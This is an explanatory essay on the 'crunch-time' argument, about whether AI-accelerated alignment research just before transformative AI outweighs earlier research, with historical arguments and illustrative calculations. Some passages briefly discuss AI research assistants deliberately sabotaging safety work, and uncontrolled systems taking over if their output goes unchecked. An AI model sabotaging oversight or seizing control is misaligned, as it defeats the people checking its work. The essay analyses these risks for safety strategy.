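# The crunch-time argument: whether the last years before transformative AI outweigh earlier years of alignment research

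## What the argument claims

The crunch-time argument holds that AI systems will multiply the output of AI safety research shortly before the most consequential AI arrives, so the last years or months of research will count for far more than the years before them. People who accept it usually conclude that protecting or lengthening that last stretch is worth more than hiring additional researchers today. Parts of the reasoning go back to a 2014 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, and the argument bears on current proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. How much safety research such a delay would add depends heavily on which part of the period before superintelligence it lengthens.

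### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, including by automating research. The comparison comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and readers tend to underestimate how large a change it implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser illustrated the scale by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition after the Industrial Revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. Holden Karnofsky's fuller 2016 definition, quoted in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, includes AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, without their help. The definition is still vague. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019),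 it is "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. Some vagueness is acceptable for the crunch-time argument, which is mostly about the stage just before transformative AI.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, while capabilities research is work on making them more powerful. Much of the day-to-day work is similar (training models, running experiments, reading results), so an AI system that helps with one may well help with the other, though not necessarily equally.

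Crunch time is the period just before transformative AI in which AI systems already speed up research but people can still control them. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for any period when decisions about AI matter unusually much. *AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the most careful version of the narrow sense. It describes a "sweet spot" in which frontier systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. The upper boundary of this zone depends on the countermeasures. Better security and monitoring let people work with more capable systems at the same risk, which can widen the zone even if nobody slows AI development.

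Late time is calendar time within crunch time. The early years are the years before crunch time, when people do nearly all alignment research. Headcount is the number of people doing alignment research. The research multiplier is the ratio of research done in a given period with AI help to research done in the same period without it. At a multiplier of 20, one month with AI help produces as much research as twenty months without it.

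### Three claims under one name

The usual short form of the argument combines two claims. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, reports them as the remark that most of the relevant work will happen at crunch time and that most work being done now is marginal. The second claim does not follow from the first, at least not without further assumptions. A third claim, about what people should do, often accompanies them.

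The share claim is that most useful alignment work will be done in the last years before transformative AI. This is a prediction about when the work will happen, and no recommendation follows from it alone.

The marginal-value claim is that an extra month in the last years before transformative AI is worth more than an extra month earlier. This is the claim that matters to anyone choosing when to slow down. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts on how and when to slow AI development, accepts it "roughly" but warns that the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals.

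Crunch time could account for most of the useful work even if an extra month of it would add very little. For example, AI systems might solve every problem within their reach in the first few weeks, leaving only problems that have to wait for a slow experiment. Conversely, each week of crunch time could be enormously productive, but if it lasts only six weeks, the decade of human work before it could still contribute more in total.

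The comparison claim is that preserving time late in AI development helps alignment more than adding researchers in the early years. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez defended a claim of this type in a November 2022 post, arguing that more alignment researchers should work on "buying time" and fewer on technical research. Their case rested partly on AI assistance, but they also argued that a delay gives time to the whole field at once, including its most productive people, and that near the end the field should be larger and know better what kind of system it has to align. They also distinguished delays by when they occur. Slowing capabilities research in general gives the field an extra year, but without powerful AI assistants or a clear view of the final system's design. The field has both during the extra year if a developer stops when it is about to deploy a dangerous system.

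So "more time" is ambiguous, and the comparison claim is plausible only for time added at the right point. Some people conclude that the best strategy is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this position among common reasons for not slowing down now. The strategy requires much more than the marginal-value claim, because somebody must actually be able to stop. Carlsmith thinks a limited amount of restraint is most useful inside the sweet spot, but he still finds it reasonable to doubt anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last second.

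### What has to be true

Five premises carry the argument, and the three claims do not need all of them equally.

All three claims depend on AI systems speeding up alignment research substantially before they become uncontrollable. Otherwise, the last years have only the smaller advantages of a bigger field and a clearer view of the problem. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the order in which capabilities arrive could prevent this speedup. AI systems might become superb at the research that improves the next AI system but be poor at everything else, including safety research, despite the similarity between the two. Developers would then know that they had six months left, then three, and still have no useful AI assistant for alignment. Cotra does not expect quite so bad an ordering, because a large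 part of safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and the people she knows who get big speedups from AI are safety researchers. A more basic doubt is whether there will be a distinct crunch-time period at all. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) denies that there will be a clear gap between AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and powerful AI agents deployed at scale. If that is right, the helpful systems and the risky ones will be in use at the same time, with no identifiable quiet interval in between.

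Crunch time also has to last long enough to use. The share claim depends on this most directly, since the amount of work done in the period is the rate multiplied by the duration. The marginal-value claim needs only enough time for people to notice that crunch time has begun and switch their systems to new work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said the period must last six months to a year even without a deliberate slowdown, and that the plan fails if AI goes from general competence to superintelligence within days or weeks. The comparison claim also requires that somebody be able to lengthen the period. A single developer can lengthen it by no more than its lead in months over its nearest competitor, unless the competitors slow down too.

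A research multiplier of 20 for alignment depends on how many AI systems work on alignment, as well as on the systems themselves. If the companies' plans fail, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that they never switch their AI labour to safety work. She suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put 100 of them on safety. All three claims weaken as alignment's share of the AI labour falls. The comparison claim may be somewhat less affected, because a developer that gains a month by holding back capabilities research also frees the AI labour that research was using. A month gained this way could bring more alignment work than an average month of crunch time.

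All three claims also assume that people can tell good results from bad ones, because the claims are about useful work. A thousand proposals that nobody can evaluate may be worth less than one that somebody can. According to Cotra, checking everything would make checking the bottleneck and remove the speedup, while checking little would give systems of unknown loyalty the power to take over. Deliberate sabotage, which Carlsmith lists among his most serious concerns, makes checking harder than it is in ordinary science, where mistakes are not hidden on purpose. How well people can check results probably determines how large the multiplier can be.

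The last premise is that late work does not require early work as an input, or at least not much more early work than people will do anyway. The share and marginal-value claims can be true without this premise. Suppose that two-thirds of all useful alignment work will happen in late time, that a late month is worth twenty early ones, and that none of the late work can succeed unless people have first worked out how to check it. Both claims would be true, but the comparison claim would fail because neglecting the early work would still be a disaster.

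Early work could be necessary because some research needs serial time, the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps takes however many workers are added. If a method takes four years of successive experiments to mature, a huge AI workforce in the fifth year cannot make up for missing experiments unless it can also run them faster. Early work could also make late work better. In the multiplicative model, AI research is worth more when the people directing it understand the problem better. Some people hold a stronger position, which Carlsmith describes and rejects. They think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment, so crunch time would be unusable without that early progress.

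### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten years remain before transformative AI. People produce 1 unit of alignment research in each of the first nine years, and AI systems raise output to 20 units in the last year. The last year then accounts for 20 of the 29 units, or 69 per cent, so the share claim is true in this example.

An extra month adds about 0.08 units (1/12) in the early years and about 1.7 units (20/12) at the end. The marginal-value claim is therefore true, since the later month adds 20 times as much.

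If the field had ten per cent more researchers through all nine early years, each as productive as the existing ones, they would add 0.9 units. This is a little over half of what the one extra month at the end adds, and about sixteen extra days at the end would match it. The comparison claim is therefore also true, at least in units of research.

If the multiplier is 3, the ten years yield 12 units, of which the last year contributes 3, or 25 per cent. A late month is still worth three early months, but it adds only 0.25 units, while the additional researchers add 0.9. It would take 3.6 late months to match them.

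| Research multiplier in the last year | Share of all work done in the last year | Units from one extra late month | Units from 10% more early researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 1.67 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 53% | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The three claims require different multipliers. The marginal-value claim holds for any multiplier above 1. The share claim needs a multiplier above 9, because the last year has to outweigh the nine others combined. The comparison claim, with these particular options, needs one above 10.8. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022. Across that range, adding researchers is the better option in this example, though only narrowly at 10, so the case for buying time would have to rest on the other advantages of late time or on gaining more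 than a month.

If a premise fails, the sum must be discounted. For example, if nobody can verify 10 of the last year's 20 units, the effective multiplier is 10 and the comparison reverses. If crunch time lasts one month instead of twelve, after the same nine early years, it yields 1.7 of 10.7 units, about 16 per cent. The share claim then fails, but another month at the same rate would still add 1.7 units, so the other two claims hold, provided that anyone can organise the work that quickly.

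The calculation also assumes the additive model, in which human and AI research add up towards a fixed amount of needed work. If the additional researchers stay on for the last year and only add their own labour, they contribute another 0.1 units, which changes little. If their understanding raises the output of the whole last year by ten per cent, they contribute another 2 units, making 2.9 in all, and they beat the extra month even at a multiplier of 20. The result also depends on how much work is needed. If the field needs exactly 30 units, the extra month takes it from 29 to over 30, while the additional researchers, on the original figures, leave it just short. If it needs 60, neither is enough.

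The calculation also leaves out prices. Employing ten per cent more researchers for nine years costs money for salaries, training and supervision, which a foundation can provide. A foundation cannot simply buy an extra month at the end, because a frontier developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. Someone deciding where to put a grant therefore has to multiply the 1.7 units by the chance that the grant would produce the month. With the multiplier at 20, the researchers are the better use of the grant if that chance is below 54 per cent.

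## 2014 to 2021: Early reasons for doing safety research late

People argued for late safety research well before AI systems could help with it. In July 2014 Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He wrote about existential risk in general (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), with AI as the main example. He found one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

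### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness favours late work, because the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and how best to tackle it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might learn afterwards that AI was not the most important risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she would have achieved more by working later.

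Course setting favours early work because a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. If a movement is training specialists in one risk but needs people with flexible skills, it should find this out in its second year rather than its twentieth. Self-improvement also favours early work. A degree, political influence or a better-run organisation lasts for years and is easy to maintain, so people who acquire it early have longer to use it.

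Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment may yield much more, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that growing too quickly may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

The last effect, serial depth, is that some research may have to be done in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. He accepted that nobody should save all the research for the final year, but he could not tell how many years ahead it had to begin. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. In 2023, critics of late work put far more weight on serial depth.

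Ord roughly estimated two of these effects. He found it quite plausible that doing specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. He found it equally plausible that labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, an early hour of recruitment is worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research. Ord did not draw that conclusion, and he based neither number on a model or data.

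Both tenfold estimates depend on how far away the risk is. Ord used a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the "Top 100" AI researchers who responded. This gave him 25 to 35 years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives 10 to 25 per cent as the historical yearly growth of the effective altruism community, which included Ord and much of the early AI safety field. At those rates, tenfold growth takes 10 to 24 years, which fits within Ord's timeline, but five years would give a factor of only 1.6 to 3. Nearsightedness also shrinks as the risk approaches, so neither estimate applies directly to someone who expects transformative AI soon.

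Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, with most of the research on specific risks coming after that. He still wanted some early research because it could show whether a risk was credible and which parts of it to study, and could give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. A movement that stayed abstract for too long would also struggle to raise money and keep its members. In each case, early research is valuable mainly because it improves or enlarges the later effort.

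In Ord's essay, humans do all the research, and later researchers do better because they have better information and tools that other people have built in the meantime. His argument is about the value of an hour of labour, whereas the crunch-time argument is mostly about how many hours' worth of research fit into a month. The two could reinforce each other, since an AI workforce is worth more when it is directed at the right problem. But multiplying Ord's ten by a research multiplier of 20 would count the benefit of better tools twice, because both figures include it.

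His essay also gives little support to the comparison claim. Growth is a reason to recruit early, so that the field is large by the time people know what to work on. Someone could therefore accept everything Ord wrote about nearsightedness and still spend the next grant on recruiting.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson favored late work more strongly than Ord and did not make Ord's exception for growth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that people should wait because they will know more later and will have more to spend if they save their resources now. He compared early field-building to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war. He argued that a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it, and that decades of premature warnings might teach the public to ignore the real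 one.

This advice depended on Hanson's view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Most forecasters now expect it much sooner. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes a chart of forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, on which the average time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. If transformative AI is ten years away and a research field takes ten years to build, then by Hanson's own rule the building should start now.

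He also allowed one exception, which he had set out two years earlier in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. "Foom" is a sudden, local intelligence explosion, in which one small team's AI system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Law, competition and politics could not restrain such a system, so safety would depend on its initial design. People would have to do the safety work beforehand and, because they could not predict the date, begin now. Hanson thought this scenario unlikely, and it would leave almost no late period in which to do safety research.

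A commenter on the 2017 post came closer to the crunch-time argument, suggesting that once real systems exist, people could use the friendlier ones to help control the others. The commenter did not discuss how to tell which ones were friendly.

### What to do when the date is unknown

Advice to do research later is hard to follow when nobody knows how much time is left. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that if the risk comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each additional hour of work matters more. Ord added this to his essay as a major further reason for early research, which is a hedge against the risk coming sooner than expected.

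In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this into a model. He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at it arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He argued that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total number the problem will ever receive.

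The value of soon work relative to later work is then the product of three ratios:

value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total amount of work the problem will receive. The last ratio is inverted because extra work helps less on problems that receive more work overall. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. These included estimates of h, the work already done on each problem, which he used in a second model.

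| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work received, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the median values, the first model gives a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though the soon problem is much less likely to arise.

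In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The second rests on the opposite assumption, that all work on a problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. Raising the total by 1 per cent today then leaves it 1 per cent higher at every later date, and under logarithmic returns a 1 per cent increase is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The relative value of earlier and later work therefore depends on how much work it takes to produce that 1 per cent, which depends on h. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so later work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to scenarios in which AI arrives early.

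The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest estimate for the ratio of total work changes the 3.3 to about 0.5, and the highest changes it to 10. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. His median ratio of 0.22 also gives the soon period, which ends in 2035, less than a fifth of the total probability, which now looks low.

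He did not consider how AI labour would change the model. Suppose people do 100 units of research if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes later, which matches the median ratio of 10. If AI systems then add 1,000 units in either case, the ratio falls to 2,000/1,100, or about 1.8, and the first model's answer drops from 3.3 to 0.6. If people could count on AI systems to do a large amount of research during crunch time, they would have much less reason to hedge, because the early scenario would no longer be so short of research.

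But AI labour may not be equally dependable in both cases. Forethought expects little time to use controlled AI labour if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and thinks an extended period is more likely if this happens in 2035 or 2045. If AI systems have time to add only 100 units in the soon scenario, the ratio returns to 10 and hedging looks as good as before. In a note it calls rough, Forethought recommends that people who can do direct work immediately concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders have more reason to plan for the longer end, partly because they may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers by then.

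Funders must also decide when to spend their capital. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent. In most of their cases, the best schedule was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the interest. The timing of overall spending may therefore matter much less than Ord's tenfold estimates suggest, although those estimates concern when to do each kind of work.

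Ord now gives more weight to hedging. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He urged governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, and noted that direct safety work gains value now because it is more neglected than it will be later. But he suspected that people already working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field or training students. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that pays off in five years keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

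### Preparing for "final crunch time"

By 2021 some people in the field expected most alignment work to happen in the last few months or years before transformative AI. Part of their reasoning was the nearsightedness argument again, that researchers would know by then what the systems looked like. Researchers could also try ideas on those systems and quickly see whether they worked. A post from that year assumed this and asked what people should prepare. It called the last stretch "final crunch time", to distinguish it from "crunch time" meaning the whole century. Readers tended to drop "final", and the author later regretted choosing the phrase.

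The first thing to prepare was alignment researchers' access to the most capable systems and their ability to get results into the systems that companies deploy. This takes years of hiring and building trust. A researcher outside these companies who finds a solution in the last three months before transformative AI may be unable to get anyone to use it.

The research itself might also be very different. In 2021 much alignment work was theoretical, partly because some researchers thought that patches for visible failures would not hold up in new situations, and partly because researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on. In crunch time they would have such systems. The post described a hypothetical sandbox in which researchers could quickly try many designs and training schemes and inspect the results. Another AI system would watch these experiments, look for general principles of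 alignment and perhaps design further experiments. A theorem prover would turn the principles into precise criteria for judging a design. Unlike in Ord's account, AI systems would do part of the research, under human direction.

Most of the other proposals were about how researchers should prepare. They should study machine learning and the relevant mathematics, and possibly neuroscience, computer security and geopolitics. They should practise noticing when a line of research is going nowhere. They could spend a week or a month each year working without regard to cost, to find out which expensive forms of help make them more productive. They should also find out how much rest lets them get the most done, since people under pressure tend to work past the point where extra hours help. And they would need to be able to make good decisions while frightened.

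New AI tools might arrive every month or faster, so learning them quickly would be a skill of its own. The post suggested holding competitions in using unfamiliar tools, and having full-time staff turn new AI developments into methods everyone else could use. If crunch time lasts six months, a team that needs one month to learn a new tool loses a sixth of that time.

Some commenters added organisational ideas. One described "fire drills", in which a team spends a day or a week acting as though a laboratory had just announced a breakthrough. The commenter's colleagues had discussed such drills but never tried one. The same person proposed official lists of known safety problems and strategies, which people could use to check a developer's claim that its system is safe. Another commenter thought small groups who work unusually well together should form in advance.

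The post was explicitly a first draft, and it did not estimate how much alignment work would happen late or test its proposals. Still, its reasoning accepted the share claim without treating early work as marginal. If preparation doubles what a team achieves in crunch time, half of the late output can be credited to the early years.

One commenter wanted a cheaper form of preparation, a reserve of people who would switch to alignment only when someone declared crunch time. This would add researchers at the end without paying their salaries for years beforehand. But the field would have to agree in advance on who declares crunch time and on what evidence, or it could spend much of the available time arguing about whether to begin. Members of the reserve would also start without access to frontier systems or much practice at alignment research, unless they had spent some of the early years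 getting both.

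## 2022 to 2023: Trading early years and researchers for late time

The proposals of 2021 were about how to use crunch time well, with its length taken as given. By the end of 2022, people were asking whether they could lengthen it and what they should give up to do so. They could give up earlier years by letting AI improve faster at first, or give up alignment researchers by moving them to work on delaying AI. A developer with a lead also had to decide when to use it.

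### The break-even calculation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, put numbers on the first of these trades in a forum comment in February 2023. The comment was part of an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano had helped develop RLHF, and critics said it sped up AI development by making AI products more useful. He argued, in part, that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, with "faster and more abrupt change later" once they realised their mistake. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quoted and rejected this defence, and Christiano replied in the comments.

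Suppose something makes AI look a year more advanced today than it otherwise would, so the world loses a year at its present stage. Christiano thought it very plausible that transformative AI would then arrive only half a year sooner, because progress also depends on rising investment, better chips, people training for the field and companies building products, all of which take time. Impressive AI systems speed these up, but by less than a year. The world therefore gets half of the lost year back later, when AI is more capable. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the trade breaks even.

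The same reasoning works for other numbers. If f is the fraction of a lost early year that comes back as late time, and v is the value of late time relative to early time, the net result in early years is

f × v − 1

This is zero when v = 1/f.

| Fraction of the lost year that comes back | Late time must be worth | Net result if v = 2 | Net result if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times early time | 0 | +4 |
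| 0.25 | 4 times early time | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0 | no value is enough | −1 | −1 |

A commenter in a parallel discussion described a case in which all the time lost early is regained later. In it, powerful AI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button produces five years of AI research at once, followed by five years with none. The arrival date does not change, but people have much better systems to study during the five-year pause. The commenter wanted to show how much this requires, since somebody would have to be almost certain to make the same advances anyway, and making them early must not attract more money or lead to further discoveries.

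Katja Grace had raised the same possibility two months before Christiano, in AI Impacts' essay on slowing down AI. If the money available for hardware grows at its own pace, pushing ahead now may just mean slower progress later, which would give the world more time with systems that are informative but not yet catastrophic. She thought this could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis.

### Why Christiano still opposed faster progress

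Christiano also believed that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. At a ratio of ten, his half-year figure makes faster progress look worthwhile, since the world gives up one early year and gets back half a late year, which is worth five early ones. Yet he judged faster progress in 2023 to be probably net negative. He gave no calculation connecting these views, but his comment suggests how they fit together.

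He applied the tenfold ratio to *most* of the community's work and acknowledged that the average ratio was lower. A few exceptional projects can greatly raise the average value of early work. If nine-tenths of early work is worth a tenth as much as late work and the remaining tenth is worth four times as much, early work is worth about half as much as late work on average. That makes the ratio about 2, which is Christiano's break-even point.

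Christiano also thought that time in 2023 was much more valuable than time in the past, though less valuable than time closer to transformative AI. He thought faster AI progress went from good to harmful around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI would have reached its 2023 level by about 2018. Further scaling would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and been doing larger training runs. The world would have had longer to respond, and safety researchers would have done more good work.

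This example has the same proportions as his calculation. GPT-3 arrives ten years early and the systems of 2023 five years early, so five of the ten lost years are recovered. The step between them takes eight years instead of just under three. Few people would have used the lost decade for alignment research, so the trade would have sacrificed little of it. By 2023 there was a safety field that could use the time.

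Christiano was unsure about this judgement and thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind. Really good safety work might turn out to have begun only once people had systems in which they could study the risks directly. In that case, the safety work of 2023 would have mattered so little that faster progress that year was beneficial. But if catastrophically risky AI was very close, faster progress could be significantly harmful, because there would be little time left to recover what was lost.

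The calculation also doesn't specify when the lost time comes back, which matters a great deal for the crunch-time argument. Suppose an advance gives AI a year's worth of improvement at once, but others would have found the techniques behind half of that improvement within two years. After two years, AI is only half a year ahead of where it would have been. The other half year has come back during those two years, as extra time with slightly better systems. If crunch time is ten years away, it starts half a year sooner and lasts just as long as before. The relevant ratio is then between the value of time this year and its value over the next two, which could easily be below 2 even if a month of crunch time is worth ten ordinary months.

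The lost time comes back as late time only if something slow holds AI back during crunch time. This could happen if developers had already scaled up as far as their money allowed and had to wait for better chips. Without a constraint like this, the tenfold ratio should not be used in the calculation.

### Whether the lost time comes back

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued that there is no clear difference between closing a gap in people's understanding of AI and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought instead that the technique had spread at about the time models became capable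 enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

If Christiano is right about chain-of-thought, publicising it earlier would have done almost no harm, because progress depended on larger models. If Conjecture is right, publicising it earlier would have made every later system arrive sooner too. The fraction f can therefore differ between techniques. It should be high for a simple idea that many people are about to have, and low for one that might have stayed obscure. Christiano made a similar distinction when he said that failing to think of RLHF or chain-of-thought was a particularly bad reason for slow progress, because he thought other people would make up for it especially quickly.

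Replying to Christiano's comment, the company agreed that faster progress had already become harmful, but it dated the change to GPT-2 or a similar event, a year before GPT-3. Its main objection was that Christiano treated the current kind of AI as almost inevitable. Researchers might have gone on developing symbolic systems, or systems that split a problem into parts for small neural networks to solve, and the company thought either would have been safer than a single large general-purpose model. GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling such models famous, and without them the field might have gone in a very different direction. An early advance therefore does more than speed up an inevitable development, and the lost time may not be recoverable.

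This is a strong objection to the idea of building GPT-3 in 2010. It is weaker against Christiano's claim about 2023, when the field had already settled on scaling and another year of progress would mostly have continued in the same direction. The objection would be strong again for an advance that led to a new and more dangerous kind of AI.

Another challenge came from the mathematics of exponential growth. Conjecture had warned that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier, and illustrated this with a curve that starts out exponential. A commenter answered that exponentials are "memoryless". If capability doubles every d years, it follows

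C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

An advance that puts AI one year ahead replaces t with t + 1. Every later level of capability then arrives exactly one year sooner, so the early push is not magnified. But none of the year comes back either, because the time between any two levels depends only on how far apart they are:

time from C₁ to C₂ = d × log₂(C₂/C₁)

If crunch time begins at one level of capability and ends at another, the advance does not change its length. In this model f is zero, so no premium on late time can justify losing the early year. But the model cannot settle the dispute, because it assumes a constant doubling time, while Christiano claimed that progress slows after an early jump.

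One of Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts had some data on this and had compared two simple accounts of technological progress. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on time, and individual advances scatter around it. A large advance is then good luck, and later milestones arrive when they would have arrived anyway, so all of the lost time is recovered. In the second, advances of random sizes arrive at random times, with no trend for progress to return to. A large advance then makes every later milestone arrive earlier, and none of the lost time is recovered.

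In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of later progress. This fits the second account and counts against Christiano's view. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had analyzed it with rigorous statistics. Most of its trends were also close to exponential, so it might be weak evidence about a technology that is starting to run out of easy improvements.

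The colleague's view was closer to a third account, in which advances come from a limited pool and each one leaves fewer to find. In that case, progress would slow after a jump, as Christiano expected. AI Impacts had not examined this account because progress in its data was not slowing. Despite the findings, the colleague's best guess was that Christiano was right about the direction of the effect.

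Investment could also make f negative. If an advance attracts so much money that each year of progress gained now brings transformative AI fifteen months closer, the world loses a year of early time and three months of late time. In an earlier discussion of RLHF, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, partly because he expected people to discover what language models could do soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

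The half-year is Christiano's guess about a quantity that nobody had measured properly. The trade looks fairly safe if the ratio is ten, since even f = 0.1 would break even, but a ratio of 2 leaves no margin for error. If Steven Byrnes's reasons for expecting late work to go badly are correct, the ratio would be lower still.

### What a late month is worth in researchers

People who want more late time can also pay for it with headcount. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people do alignment research and that a month of their work in late time is worth ten months of it today. One more late month is then worth ten early months of work by 1,000 people:

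1,000 × 10/12 ≈ 833 researcher-years

If each new researcher is as productive as the existing ones, a funder could match the late month by employing 833 more people for one year, or 83 more for ten years.

Research fields rarely grow this smoothly, because new people duplicate each other's work, need supervision and may have to take on less promising projects. Suppose instead that output grows with the square root of headcount, so four times as many people produce twice as much. To match the late month within one early year, the field has to produce 1.83 times its normal output. That takes 1.83², or 3.36, times as many people, an increase of about 2,360 researchers.

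Hiring fewer people for longer takes fewer researcher-years. Over ten years, the field has to produce only 8.3 per cent more each year, which takes about 174 extra people, or about 1,740 researcher-years in total, compared with 2,360 for the one-year surge.

The ratio between late and early time matters at least as much as the way output grows:

| Value of a late month, in early months | Extra researchers for one year if output is proportional to headcount | Extra researchers for one year if output grows with its square root |
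|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 | 361 |
| 5 | 417 | 1,007 |
| 10 | 833 | 2,361 |

These figures compare months of work by a field of constant size. If the field doubles before crunch time, a calendar month at the end contains twice as many researcher-months, so it is worth more than the table shows. The figures are also based on the additive model, in which enough early work can always replace a month of late work. But hiring more researchers in 2023 could not replace a month of experiments on systems that did not exist yet.

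Extra time is worth more when some researchers are far more productive than others. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 researchers each produce 100 times as much as an ordinary colleague. The field then produces as much as 1,990 ordinary researchers would, and a late month is worth about 1,660 ordinary researcher-years. A hiring programme would probably find few such people.

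The work needed to gain that month is much harder to estimate. A commenter on Larsen and colleagues' post proposed a simple test. If n years remain, an average researcher who works on alignment contributes n researcher-years. If that person instead delays powerful AI by m years, a field of p alignment researchers gains m × p researcher-years. Delaying AI is the better choice when m × p is greater than n.

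With ten years left and 1,000 researchers, a person passes the test by achieving a delay of four days over those ten years. If the delay falls in late time and the ratio is ten, nine hours are enough. The commenter said they could not remember ever changing their mind so quickly because of one sentence, but later added that they had become less optimistic.

Another forum user's calculation gives a good reason for the second thoughts. The user estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working on AI capabilities. If one person cancels out the work of one capabilities researcher for ten years, and progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, AI arrives about three hours later. That delay gives the 300 alignment researchers a tenth of a researcher-year in total, whereas the same person could have contributed ten researcher-years by doing alignment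 research directly. On these assumptions, delaying AI is a hundred times less effective. If the three hours fall in late time, and late time is worth ten times as much as early time, it is still ten times less effective.

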